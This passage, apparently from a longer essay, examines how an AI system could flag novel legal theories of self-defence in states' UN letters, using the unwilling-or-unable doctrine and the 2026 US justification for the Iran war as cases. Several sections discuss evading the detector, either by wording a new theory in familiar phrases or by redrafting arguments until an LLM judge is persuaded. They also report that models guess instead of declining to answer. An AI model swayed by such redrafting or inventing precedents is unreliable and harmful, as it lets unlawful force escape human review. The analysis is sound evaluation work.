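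The full Turkish letter, which Tanç (1996) forwarded to the UN in *Cartas idénticas de fecha 27 de junio de 1996*, is also close to the American one in substance. Turkey argued that Iraq had lost control of the north, so that Turkey could neither ask Baghdad to act nor find another legitimate authority there. It did not accuse Iraq of helping the militants. But the foreign minister relied on "self-preservation and necessity" and never cited Article 51. In another letter that October, Turkey (1996) again wrote that Iraq was not in a position to prevent terrorist acts from its territory.

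Deeks goes back much further, listing in her appendix 39 cases between 1817 and 2011 in which a state used force on another's territory, without consent, against an armed group or a third state. She marks ten in which the acting state invoked the doctrine or a closely related concept. The earliest of the ten is the *Caroline*, which she marks because Britain argued that the United States could not or would not stop the rebels. She finds the doctrine's roots in the law of neutrality, which lets a country at war attack enemy forces on neutral territory if the neutral state fails to remove them.

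Other scholars give different histories of the doctrine. Brunnée and Toope name Israel as the first state to assert it, in the 1970s, and date American use from the 1990s. They exclude the 2001 letters on Afghanistan, while Deeks includes that war among her ten cases. In *'Bombable geographies' and the international Monroe*, Gurmendi Dunkelberg (2024) argues that the doctrine is neither a longstanding principle nor a recent innovation. He describes an imperial logic that appears whenever powerful states need to treat some region as open to bombing. Mexico called the doctrine a "novel interpretation" in its 2025 position paper, yet the paper's list of letters that used the doctrine includes an American one from 1998.

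The strongest evidence is the Turkish letter, in which Turkey made the central argument to the UN in nearly the same words long before 2014. The doctrine also had a name and a scholarly literature by then. *Piercing the Shield of Sovereignty* (Williams, 2013), published a year before the American letter, is a full article on its legal status.

That does not show that other states had accepted it. In 2012 Deeks found no state that clearly followed the test out of a sense of legal obligation, and none that rejected it. Opinio Juris, however, cites two rejections. In 2000 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, condemned Turkey's operations in Iraq, and in 2006 the Arab League rejected the test when Israel attacked Hezbollah in Lebanon.

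Scholars disagree about how many states support the doctrine. In an October 2016 survey, Chachko and Deeks found that ten states had endorsed it explicitly, three had endorsed it implicitly, nine had taken ambiguous positions and four had objected. Brunnée and Toope think this overstates the support. They would not count Germany or Belgium, which used the narrower argument about territorial control. They also doubt that Britain belongs on the list, because its prime minister invoked the doctrine in public but Britain never invoked it in its letters to the Council.

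A test should therefore use narrower questions that a person can check against documents, rather than whether "the doctrine" was new. One such question is whether any government had told the UN before September 23, 2014 that another state's inability to stop an armed group permits force on its territory. Turkey had done so in its letter.

### Splitting the letter into elements

A detector could begin by breaking each claim into five elements: who attacked, when, where the government is using force, on whose behalf, and why force is necessary. Power's letter contains two claims, so a table of their elements needs two columns.

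| Element | Strikes on ISIL | Strikes on the Khorasan Group |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacked | An armed group | Members of al-Qaida; no attack described |
| When | Attacks on Iraq are continuing | Blank; the letter mentions only "threats" |
| Where | Syria, without its consent | Syria, without its consent |
| On whose behalf | Iraq, at its request | The United States, its partners and allies |
| Why necessary | Syria cannot and will not stop the group | Not given separately; perhaps the same reason |

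The blanks matter as much as the entries because a system that summarized the letter as one claim would apply Iraq's request and the continuing attacks to both operations, and would not record that Power described no attack by the Khorasan Group.

Experts may also be tempted to supply reasons that a letter leaves out. According to Opinio Juris, Deeks read the British letter as implicitly adopting the doctrine. That may be a fair guess about what British lawyers thought, since the letter gives no other reason for acting without Syria's consent. But a corpus should leave the "why necessary" entry blank, because the letter doesn't state the doctrine.

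Legal argument mining is the field that develops software to extract arguments from legal texts. A builder can test the model on Article 51 letters directly rather than rely on the field's results from other kinds of documents. The letters are short, so a lawyer could fill in the five elements for a hundred of them within a few weeks, and the builder could count how often the model's entries differ from the lawyer's.

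### Retrieving the closest earlier claims

The system then searches the corpus for the nearest match to each element. It should search by meaning as well as by exact words, because Turkey's 2015 phrase "neither capable of nor willing" expresses the same idea as "unwilling or unable".

The result depends heavily on what the corpus contains. A corpus restricted to Article 51 letters would exclude the argument Israel made in a 1981 Council meeting and the Turkish letter of 1996, which does not cite Article 51. It would include the American letter of August 1998 about strikes on Sudan and Afghanistan, but Deeks describes the justification for those strikes as concerning governments that were not willing to suppress terrorists. A detector with this corpus could reasonably report that nobody had yet relied on inability alone, but the same report would be wrong with the wider corpus.

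Citation errors can also mislead the search. Brunnée and Toope found that a 2016 US government legal report attributed Canada's letter to France. Their footnote gives the Australian letter the UN document number of the French one. A detector that relied on either label would attribute the doctrine to France, which had carefully avoided it. This is a good reason to make the system display the original letter next to its result.

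A less demanding approach would be to measure how unusual the letter's text is, which computer scientists call out-of-distribution detection. *NLP-ADBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared nineteen such methods on eight collections of text, including news articles and spam, and found that none was best on all of them. Even a method that worked well on every collection would detect unusual text rather than new legal arguments. It could flag a familiar argument because the letter used the name "Khorasan Group", which was unfamiliar in September 2014, and it would miss a new argument written in standard diplomatic language.

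### Comparing propositions and combinations

After the system finds the nearest texts, the model must check whether any of them states the same proposition. For Power's letter, the proposition would be that a state may use force against an armed group in another state, without that state's consent, if the government there is unwilling or unable to stop the group. The model should determine only whether the earlier text states this. It should not judge whether the argument is convincing, because a skilled advocate could exploit that. It should also quote the passage it relies on, so that ordinary software can confirm that the words are in the corpus.

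The 2014 letter fails this test of novelty because the Turkish letter matches. The system then checks the combination of elements. Patent examiners make a similar distinction. An invention generally lacks novelty only if a single earlier source discloses every part of it. If the parts are spread across several sources, the examiner asks whether combining them would have been obvious.

Precedents for Power's combination of claims are harder to find than precedents for her rule. She claimed a right to act on behalf of one state, against an armed group, on the territory of a second state whose government was itself fighting that group. Turkey and Israel were defending themselves. The American and British letters of 2001 blamed the government in Afghanistan for supporting al-Qaida. The closest case in Deeks's appendix may be the American operation against the Viet Cong in Cambodia in 1970, since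 the United States was then fighting in defense of South Vietnam. Deeks does not mark it as a case in which the United States invoked the doctrine, so a reviewer would have to read what the United States told the Council at the time.

There had been no attack by Khorasan, and the letter did not say one was imminent, so this claim resembles the claim that a state may strike a threat before it is imminent. Corten reads the letter this way, as a broad claim to preventive self-defense. That theory was also old and disputed in 2014, but it is not the one that made the letter famous.

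Applying the procedure by hand would therefore end in a referral with an explanation: the rule has a 1996 precedent that other states contested, the collective version has no confirmed precedent, and the Khorasan claim lacks an essential element. This explanation would help a reviewer more than the single word "novel", and it remains useful whichever historian of the doctrine is right.

*PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how well models make such comparisons. It tested language models on 8,143 American patent examination records. The models were fairly good at finding relevant earlier documents and the right paragraphs in them, but they struggled to judge whether the claim was new or obvious. Newer models may do better, but the result still suggests that a builder should measure search and judgment separately, because a good search score could hide poor judgment.

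### Repeated readings and confident guesses

Another check is to have the model read the claim several times and count how often it reaches the same answer. If it concludes in nine readings out of ten that the Turkish letter asserts the same proposition, the match is probably clear. If the readings split five to five, a person should review the claim.

Human readers also disagree about these letters. Corten counts Germany's letter as an implicit use of the doctrine, while Brunnée and Toope treat it as a separate and narrower argument. If a detector's readings of that letter differed, the difference would reflect a real ambiguity.

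*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how to reduce such disagreement. A panel of models interpreted the same rules in 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. The models agreed more often after the researchers rewrote ambiguous rules, and also after they told the models how to interpret the rules. That is helpful for an AI that must apply a settled rule consistently. In a novelty detector, however, an instruction that forces the readings to agree could remove the disagreement that the builder wants to measure as a warning sign.

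Ten readings by one model can also agree on a wrong answer, because they share the model's weaknesses. If the corpus lacks the Turkish letter, all ten may classify the argument as new with high confidence. Using models from different companies helps somewhat, although they were probably trained on much of the same text.

The opposite error is more dangerous. A model that invents a precedent makes a new theory look familiar, so nobody refers it to a reviewer. Models differ greatly in how readily they make things up. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested twenty models on questions with no proper answer, including some with false premises. They found that extra training in reasoning made models an average of 24 percent worse at declining to answer.

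More recent figures show that this weakness varies by model. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59 percent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. The firm's October results put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent and Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. These were questions of general fact, so the percentages do not carry over to Article 51 letters, but they suggest that a builder should choose a model partly by how rarely it guesses when it cannot answer correctly. The check on quoted passages would catch an invented precedent, but not a genuine passage that the model had misread.

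### Turning a score into a referral

The steps so far produce a mixture of matches, gaps and disagreements. To decide when to refer a claim, the builder can combine them into a single novelty score, with a higher number for a claim that has fewer close relatives in the corpus. The score means little by itself. A 70 might be rare or quite ordinary, so the system compares it with the scores of earlier letters:

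p = (1 + number of earlier letters scoring at least as new) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier letters in the comparison. If two of 99 earlier letters score at least as high as the new one, p = (1 + 2) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the new letter itself. A small p means few earlier letters looked as novel as this one.

If the system refers every claim with p of 0.10 or less, it should refer at most about one in ten ordinary letters. The number of earlier letters limits how strict the rule can be, because the lowest possible p is 0.01 with 99 earlier letters and 0.10 with nine.

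The 0.03 means that an ordinary letter would score this high about three times in a hundred. It does not mean there is a 3 percent chance that the theory is familiar. The rule limits only false referrals and does not guarantee that a novel theory will score high enough for referral.

The builder needs to keep the 99 letters out of the part of the corpus the system searches. Otherwise each would match itself and score as perfectly familiar, and almost any new letter would look novel by comparison. Near-copies cause the same problem, so Iraq's 103 letters about its airspace should count as one letter.

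The calculation also assumes that the 100 letters are exchangeable, so that the newest is no more likely to stand out than any other. State practice violates this assumption. Sievers and Daws found that, apart from one Israeli letter in 2006, the UN's group of Western states sent no letters citing Article 51 between 2001 and 2014. In 2014 and 2015 they sent eleven. A detector calibrated on the earlier years would have received a burst of letters from different governments about a different kind of enemy, and it might have referred many of them only because the subject had changed.

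Recalibrating on recent letters would reduce those false referrals, but it could also make the system treat a new kind of argument as normal before other states have had time to respond. The builder could instead keep the old comparison alongside the new one and refer any claim that either flags.

The assumption also fails when a government lawyer who knows how the detector works copies old phrases and cites old letters until a new theory's score falls. Nothing suggests that Power's staff borrowed the Turkish sentence for this purpose, but the match shows how easily a new combination can be expressed in familiar wording. Changing the threshold doesn't solve this, because the lawyer can write to fit it. Checking the elements separately helps, since a new beneficiary or a missing attack is harder to disguise than an unusual phrase. Keeping some of the tests secret would help too.

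### Errors among 78 claims

Mexico counted 78 invocations of Article 51 over about four years. To illustrate the error rates, suppose that five of them contained novel theories, and that the detector catches 80 percent of those five and wrongly refers 10 percent of the other 73.

| | Referred | Not referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel theories | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Familiar theories | about 7 | about 66 | 73 |
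| All claims | about 11 | about 67 | 78 |

Familiar claims are so much more common than novel ones that nearly two-thirds of the referrals would be false, even though the detector correctly classifies 90 percent of familiar claims. Reviewers who see mostly false referrals may start to approve claims without checking them carefully.

The workload, however, would be small, since eleven referrals in four years is about three a year. Even if the detector wrongly referred 30 percent of familiar claims, reviewers would see around 22 false referrals over the same period, or five or six a year. A missed theory could lead to an unlawful war, so a builder should accept more false referrals in return for fewer misses.

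A 10 percent rate of false referrals would be a bigger problem if an armed force used the detector on every draft operation. Thousands of drafts a year would produce hundreds of false referrals, so the builder would need a stricter threshold or a quick first review.

### Why 2014 is an unfair test for today's models

Testing whether a current model flags Power's letter would prove little, even if the corpus contained only material available on September 22, 2014. The model's training data almost certainly include the letter and years of articles that call its argument new, old or unlawful. The model might flag the letter because its training data cover the controversy, or pass it because the phrase "unwilling or unable" is now common.

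Changing the countries and dates in the letter would not help much, because the system would still recognize the doctrine's wording. A test that paraphrased the wording would not show whether the system can handle the original. A model trained only on text from before September 2014 would not have seen the letter, but it would also have far less text to learn from than current systems, so its failures would be weak evidence about theirs.

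A better method is to freeze a model and test it on letters that governments write after its training data end. For a model whose data end before September 2025, one test could be President Trump's report on that month's Caribbean boat strike, quoted by Just Security, which applied the doctrine to drug trafficking. Lawyers would have to decide which elements were new before seeing the model's answer, and record their disagreements.

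Such a test is fair but slow. If five novel theories appeared in four years and a frozen model detected four, its measured detection rate would be 80 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 99 percent. Builders could add cases by asking lawyers to invent letters, some with a new theory hidden among standard phrases. This would give a larger sample with known answers, although a theory invented for a test may be easier to spot than one that a government has good reason to make look ordinary.

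## The 2026 memorandum on the Iran war: a new argument made of old parts

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, days after US-Iranian talks had ended without a result. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and much of the country's leadership. The US government later defended the war with a self-defense theory that a detector could easily miss, because nearly every part of it had appeared before.

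### From the March letter to the April statement

Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, reported the war to the Security Council in the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). He wrote that the United States was defending itself and, in collective self-defense, Israel. He called the war "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" that an American letter had addressed in June 2025. He also argued, more conventionally, that peaceful measures had failed and that anyone judging how imminent the Iranian threat was had to consider Iran's conduct since 1979.

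A ceasefire paused the fighting on April 8. On April 21 the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, gave a much longer justification in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), titled after the American name for the campaign. The department posted it online but did not send it to the media, according to The Straits Times' *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran’s ‘aggression’ over decades*. Ten days later President Trump faced a deadline under the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law, to get Congress's approval for the war or move to end it.

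Rubinstein's statement, which some critics call a memorandum, differs from the letter because he wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He relies instead on the continuing-conflict theory, the claim that a new attack needs no fresh justification because it continues an armed conflict already under way.

### The theory, premise by premise

Rubinstein's argument has five premises:

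1. Iran attacked the United States and Israel, both directly and through armed groups it supports, which gave each of them a right of self-defense.
2. These attacks started an armed conflict between Iran and Israel, in 2024 at the latest, and another between Iran and the United States.
3. Israel asked for help, so the United States could join Israel's conflict in collective self-defense. It did so in June 2025, when it bombed three Iranian nuclear sites.
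4. The ceasefire that followed was only a pause, and the conflict was still going on in February 2026.
5. While a conflict lasts, a state that lawfully began to defend itself need not show again that an attack is imminent, or that force is necessary and proportionate.

If all five hold, the strikes of February 28 needed no new armed attack to justify them. As a fallback, Rubinstein argues that the strikes would still satisfy necessity and proportionality, given the scale of the Iranian threat.

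For the attacks on Americans, he lists the 1983 bombing in Lebanon that killed 241 US service members, roadside bombs that killed at least 600 Americans in Iraq, and well over 100 attacks in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. For Israel, he relies mainly on the missiles and drones that Iran launched in April and October 2024.

Rubinstein applies two tests to show that the conflict had not ended. Under the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, hostilities end when the opposing sides decide to end them and do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) looks for a general close of military operations, after which nobody can reasonably expect the fighting to resume. He argues that the ceasefire met neither test because all sides kept planning for more fighting in case diplomacy failed.

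### Where the parts came from

The rule about imminence comes from a speech that Brian Egan, an earlier Legal Adviser, gave in April 2016 about the campaign against ISIL (published in Lawfare as *State Department Legal Adviser Brian Egan's Speech at ASIL*). Egan said that once a state has lawfully used force in self-defense "against a particular armed group", it need not reassess imminence before every later action against that group, "provided that hostilities have not ended". This made sense for ISIL, which was still fighting.

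Rubinstein quotes Egan accurately but extends the rule to another state and to necessity and proportionality. Egan spoke of an armed group and mentioned only imminence. In the same speech, he said that force in self-defense must be necessary to address the threat that gave rise to the right.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and retired army officer, had already applied Egan's rule to Iran in 2023. His article for the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), where he is a fellow, is titled *The United States and Iran are in an Armed Conflict*. It cites a count of roughly 80 attacks on US personnel since 2021, which Corn blames on Iran, and four American responses. Corn argued that if each attack was a separate event, responding after it ended could be unlawful retaliation. The United States needed no separate justification for each response, however, if the attacks belonged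 to one continuing conflict. He conceded that international law offers little guidance on how long such a conflict lasts.

Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany made a similar argument about Israel's attack on Iran of June 13, 2025. In Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, written while the fighting continued, they favored treating the attack as a new stage of a single conflict that included Israel's direct clashes with Iran in 2024 and its war with Iran's allies. On their view, Israel could respond to a serious new threat within that conflict before it became imminent. But they held that necessity and proportionality apply throughout a conflict, and considered proportionality the harder legal question in this case.

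The US government took up part of this idea two weeks after the Israeli attack. In the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the diplomat Dorothy Shea described that attack as the latest stage of an international armed conflict between Israel and Iran. In March 2026 Waltz cited her letter but described America's own war as a stage of the conflict.

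The oldest part is the claim that necessity and proportionality stop mattering once a war is under way. In *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), Brian Finucane, who once helped draft such letters for the US government, links this claim to the late Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein. Dinstein wrote that a state may wage a war of self-defense until the enemy is "utterly crushed". Cohen and Shany also cite his position and say it seems to have general support in state practice, although most recent scholars reject it.

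### The case for the theory

The law of war supports the idea that a conflict can continue through a long pause. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general who teaches law at Duke University, defends the war in *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026). He cites a 1995 ruling by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that the law of war applies until a "general conclusion of peace". The United States and Israel have never reached such a peace with Iran.

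Dunlap also answers the objection that Iran's attacks were too small or too indirect. The ICJ held in the *Nicaragua* case that arming and training a hostile group is a use of force. The United States treats any illegal use of force as an armed attack, so on its view Iran's support for militias could justify self-defense. Dunlap adds the "accumulation of events" doctrine, under which small incidents can together amount to an armed attack. The scholar Tom Ruys has found that several states, including the United States, Russia, China and Iran itself, have relied on it.

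The absence of an imminent attack matters much less if the conflict was already ongoing. A Lawfare analysis of the June 2025 strikes gives the example of a tank parked far behind the front. The tank poses no imminent threat, but an enemy already at war may destroy it because it could fight later. In March 2026, Corn and the law professor Orde Kittrie applied this reasoning to the new war in an opinion article that JINSA also carries. They argued that the American right of self-defense lasts until Iran no longer has the will or the capacity to attack.

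In the Lieber Institute's *Revisiting Application of Jus ad Bellum during an Ongoing International Armed Conflict* (2026), legal consultant Olivia Flasch adds a practical argument for keeping the two bodies of law separate. If resuming force after every lull required a new justification, she argues, the victim and the aggressor could switch roles during a war. Ukraine, for example, might become the aggressor by striking Russia after a quiet period. Rubinstein similarly argues that a state should not lose its right of self-defense for trying in good faith to negotiate.

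Dunlap argues separately that Iran did pose an imminent threat, if "imminent" means that the last good opportunity to act is about to pass. He quotes Secretary of State Marco Rubio's estimate that within a year or a year and a half, Iran would have too many missiles and drones to stop. Rubinstein discusses similar considerations but presents them only as context.

### The critics' case and the replies

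Finucane's second article, *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* (Just Security), argues that Rubinstein never shows an armed attack that could justify the war. The statement names no Iranian attack on the United States or Israel after June 2025. For most of the older attacks on Americans, it does not explain why they are legally attributable to Iran. Iran's two barrages against Israel in 2024 came after Israeli attacks, including one that killed Iranian officials at a government building in Damascus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that a state that uses force must justify it, so gaps in this record weaken the United States' case.

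Dunlap's points about proxies and accumulated events are a partial reply. They could explain how a right of self-defense arose in 2023 or 2024, when militias frequently attacked American bases, but they do less to explain why that right still permitted a large war in 2026, after an eight-month ceasefire.

Finucane also argues that the statement confuses the rules on starting a war (*jus ad bellum*) with the rules on fighting one (*jus in bello*). The rules on fighting protect people such as prisoners and civilians, so lawyers want them to start applying early and stop applying late. According to the ICRC, the capture of a single soldier can be enough to start an international armed conflict. It would be strange if that capture also freed both governments from the rules on starting a war. Finucane points out that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was not lawful just because the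 two countries had been in an armed conflict since 2014.

Defenders can answer the Russian example, because Egan's rule covers only a state that "lawfully resorted to force", and Russia did not. But this answer makes the theory depend on who attacked first, and Rubinstein is vague about that. He says the American conflict has gone on for years and "at the very least, since June 2025", when the United States bombed Iran. Iran gives the opposite account. Its representative cited the attacks of 2025 and 2026 at a later Security Council meeting, according to the United Nations, and warned against reversing the roles of victim and aggressor.

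Rubinstein denies that he has confused the two bodies of law. If a conflict has not ended, he argues, it must be ongoing, and an ongoing conflict does not require a new analysis. The first step is true by definition, but critics dispute the second. On necessity and proportionality, he cites only Egan's sentence, which mentions neither. Finucane cites a US government framework, also from 2016, under which both limits still apply to self-defense in an ongoing conflict when force could affect other states' rights. This is strong evidence against Rubinstein's reading of the American position.

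Flasch's worry about victims becoming aggressors is more serious, but critics have a reasonable answer. The scholar Marko Milanović told her that a victim of a full-scale invasion would need a new self-defense analysis only for major escalations, or if the enemy's attacks subsided. Ukraine would not have to justify each strike, but a government that began a large bombing campaign after months of ceasefire would have to justify the campaign. Flasch is right that it can be hard to say how long a lull must be before a new analysis is required, but an attack on a country's entire leadership after an eight-month lull clearly requires one.

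Flasch accepts that her view could in theory let two states attack each other forever. She thinks this is unlikely because governments consider many things besides law before they use force. That is less reassuring for an AI system whose only task is to refuse unlawful force, since it would have no other reason to refuse.

The evidence on whether the conflict had ended is mixed. Rubinstein says the parties never declared an end to it, but Finucane quotes Trump announcing an "Official END" in June 2025. That October, the State Department listed the war between Iran and Israel among eight that Trump had ended. But Flasch quotes an Iranian intelligence chief who called the situation a "temporary pause".

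Critics argue that even if the conflict continued, the United States would still have to show necessity. Finucane notes that, according to the Omani mediators, technical talks were due to continue the week after the strikes began. In April, more than 100 international law experts wrote that starting the war clearly violated the Charter, The Straits Times reported. Overall, the critics have the better argument, mainly because the premise that removes the necessity and proportionality requirements has so little support in earlier US government statements.

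### Four kinds of novelty and several cut-off dates

The statement has some of each of the four kinds of novelty. The rule that necessity and proportionality need no reassessment appears to be new as an official American position. The statement also applies Egan's principle to a new kind of actor, a state. The facts are new because the next American strike followed an eight-month ceasefire, and the conflict with ISIL had no such ceasefire. Above all, the theory is a new combination, in which a conflict that began partly as the defense of Israel continues through a ceasefire and permits an American war without a new attack.

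The table shows the closest match to the April statement that a detector could find among the sources discussed here, at four cut-off dates, with and without scholarship in the corpus. A fuller search might find closer matches.

| Cut-off date | Government documents only | With scholarship added |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2018 | Egan's rule on imminence, for armed groups | Dinstein on necessity and proportionality |
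| End of 2023 | The same speech | Corn on the United States and Iran |
| End of 2025 | Shea's letter on a continuing conflict between Israel and Iran | Völkerrechtsblog on Israel's June strikes |
| End of March 2026 | Waltz's letter on the new war | Corn and Kittrie on the new war |

*Evaluating Israel’s Strikes in Iran* (Völkerrechtsblog, October 8, 2025), the blog post in the third row, argues that critics who called Israel's June strikes unnecessary or disproportionate applied the wrong standards. It argues that the rules on fighting should mainly govern because a conflict already existed. This is very close to Rubinstein's theory, with Israel in place of the United States.

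A corpus of only Article 51 letters would not contain Egan's speech. A detector using such a corpus, with a cut-off at the end of 2018, should refer the statement as new. A detector that included scholarship up to March 2026 would find that scholars had already made the main argument for the same war. The builder should therefore record scholarship separately from state practice. Reviewers could then see that scholars had proposed the theory but no government had asserted it in full.

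After April 21, the corpus could list the United States as having asserted the full theory. Israel would need a narrower entry. Rubinstein cites an Israeli letter of March 10 for the claim that Israel's conflict with Iran was continuing, but that claim does not show that Israel also dropped the requirements of necessity and proportionality. The builder also should not count every ally's reaction as a position on the theory. Finucane reports that Spain and, at first, Britain limited military cooperation because they considered the war illegal, but a government can reject a war without addressing the particular argument for it.

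### Why a check on single elements would miss it

Suppose a detector split the American case into the five elements used for the Syria letter. Iran and its allies are the attackers, and the United States has blamed them for attacks in earlier letters. The attacks form a continuing series, which many states have claimed before. The United States is using force in Iran, as it did in June 2025, and it already invoked the defense of Israel in Shea's letter. Rubinstein quotes Egan to explain why the United States doesn't need to show imminence again. Each element has a precedent, so a detector that searched for them one at a time could pass the theory. Checking the quotation would not help, because Egan did say those words.

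A check on the combination might catch it by testing whether any one source contains the whole argument. Egan's rule on imminence concerns armed groups, and Shea's continuing conflict is between Israel and Iran. Cohen and Shany combine a continuing conflict with a state enemy, but they keep necessity and proportionality. The detector should flag that Rubinstein takes a permission from each source and leaves out its condition. A practical test would place each quoted rule beside the claim it supports and list the changes, such as "armed group" becoming "state" and "imminence" becoming "necessity and proportionality".

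The detector can't simply refer every combination it has not seen. Suppose each of the five elements has four common values. They can combine in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, but the Harvard catalogue has only about 400 communications, so most combinations would be missing even if every communication were different. Checking two elements at a time is easier because the ten pairs have sixteen combinations of values each, or 160 in total, and 400 communications could cover many of those. In the Iran case, the revealing pair is a long pause in the attacks and a claim that necessity does not have to be shown again.

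This would still miss some new theories. A theory might be new only because it combines three familiar elements. A corpus that contains the October 2025 blog post might also produce a match for the pair, and the system would then have to detect that the match came from a scholar and concerned a different state.

### Judging the merits instead of the familiarity

If a builder instead had the AI decide whether Rubinstein is right, the quality of the advocacy could sway its decision. Suttle and Lillis's *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, first released in April 2026 and later extended, measured this effect in language models that act as judges.

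The study used fifteen appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. In each of about 24,000 trials, one of twenty judge set-ups read one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and decided the case. Some set-ups were the same model with more or less reasoning.

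Because the cases had no agreed right answer, the researchers measured whether it mattered which model had written the argument. For two advocates, their score is

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, the score is (75 − 25) / 200 = 0.25. A score of zero means that the two advocates win equally often, and 0.5 means that one always wins.

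Every judge set-up was persuadable to some extent. Stronger advocates typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, its win rate ranged from 63 percent to more than 90 percent. Some of this is desirable, since a judge should respond to a better argument. But the order in which the parties and their arguments appear has no legal significance, and when the researchers reversed it in a smaller test, between 11 and 58 percent of the decisions changed.

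A low score does not always mean good judgment. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges in the main experiment, but it changed 58 percent of its decisions when the order changed. Its choices seem to have been partly random.

The one-sided trials are closer to what a military AI would face if it received only its own government's legal case. Each judge first decided a case without arguments, then read an argument for the opposite result. The large closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI changed their answers in 7 to 19 percent of cases, while one version of the open model Qwen3-32B did so in 93 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its answer in 11 percent of cases, but in 55 percent when the prompt also included its earlier answer.

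These were domestic appeals, and newer models may be harder to sway. But a government could rewrite its case until the model accepted it. If a model accepted 7 percent of drafts and each draft were an independent attempt, the chance of it accepting at least one of twenty would be 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77 percent. Real drafts would resemble one another, so the chance would probably be lower, but a lawyer with access to the model could try far more than twenty.

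Clever wording can still fool an AI that checks only whether a theory is familiar, but its answer is easier to verify. A person can compare Egan's sentence with Rubinstein's and see within a minute that Egan's concerns armed groups and Rubinstein's concerns a state. If a builder also wants an opinion on the merits, the system should read the best opposing argument, decide the case twice with the order of the arguments swapped, and refer it to a human if the answer changes. It should not approve a novel theory based on that opinion alone.

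Human lawyers also differ over what makes a legal argument persuasive. Suttle and Lillis asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more likely to persuade a judge, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. The result of a referral may therefore depend on which lawyer reads it.

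## National legal advisers: London in 2003 and Washington in 2025

The obvious person to answer a referral is a national legal adviser, a lawyer who works for the government or armed forces that want to use force. Two episodes show how such advisers work under pressure. In 2003, British lawyers had to say whether their country could lawfully join the invasion of Iraq. In 2025, American lawyers had to say whether the armed forces could lawfully kill people on boats the government accused of carrying drugs.

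The British episode is much better documented, because a public inquiry later questioned the lawyers and published their letters. Evidence about the American one comes mostly from court filings and anonymous officials.

### Why the government's own lawyers come first

A claim of self-defense often depends on secret information that government lawyers can usually see. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, read confidential telegrams about what French diplomats had privately admitted while negotiating a UN resolution on Iraq. An outside scholar would not have known that the telegrams existed.

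Government lawyers can also answer quickly. On September 2, 2025, Admiral Frank Bradley asked the Joint Special Operations Command's top lawyer for advice before ordering a second strike on a boat his forces had already hit, according to The Intercept's *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (2025). No outside panel could have studied the question while he waited. But quick access to a lawyer did not prevent a serious dispute over the attack, which killed two shipwrecked men. A congressman who saw the video said the military's own manual did not permit the strike.

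Military lawyers know what weapons can do and what alternatives a commander has, and both matter for necessity and proportionality. At an event covered by Defense One (2025), a former military appeals judge and James McPherson, a former head of the US Navy's legal corps, said that such lawyers have historically been crucial to sound decisions during operations.

Commanders accept their own government's lawyers as authoritative. Before the invasion of Iraq, Admiral Michael Boyce, the head of the British armed forces, wanted a single line from the attorney general saying that the war was lawful. A professor's opinion, however good, would not have served his purpose. He made the attorney general's statement the first line of his directive to the troops.

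### Goldsmith on pre-emptive self-defense

Goldsmith sent his advice to the prime minister, Tony Blair, on March 7, 2003. It was secret at the time, but The Guardian printed it two years later as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005). He named three possible grounds for using force: self-defense, preventing a humanitarian catastrophe, and authorization by the Security Council.

Goldsmith accepted that a state may use force in self-defense against an imminent attack if force is the only way to avert it and the response is proportionate. He allowed that imminence might mean something different when the danger comes from terrorists or nuclear weapons. But the United States was arguing for a broader right to pre-empt future dangers, and he wrote that no such doctrine "exists or is recognised in international law".

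This is close to a good answer to a referral. A lawyer who had not written the theory compared it with the law, said where it went too far and plainly rejected it. However, the rejection did little damage to the British government's case for the war, because the government had another argument.

### The argument from Security Council resolutions

That other argument did not involve self-defense. It is relevant here because it shows how a national adviser's opinion can change as a war approaches. British lawyers called it the revival argument, and it has four steps:

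1. In 1990 the Security Council authorized states to use force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region.
2. The ceasefire of 1991 suspended this authority without ending it, on condition that Iraq gave up its weapons of mass destruction.
3. A sufficiently serious breach of the ceasefire would revive the authority to use force.
4. In November 2002, in Resolution 1441, the Council found Iraq in breach and gave it a "final opportunity" to comply. If Iraq failed again, the Council would meet to "consider" the situation.

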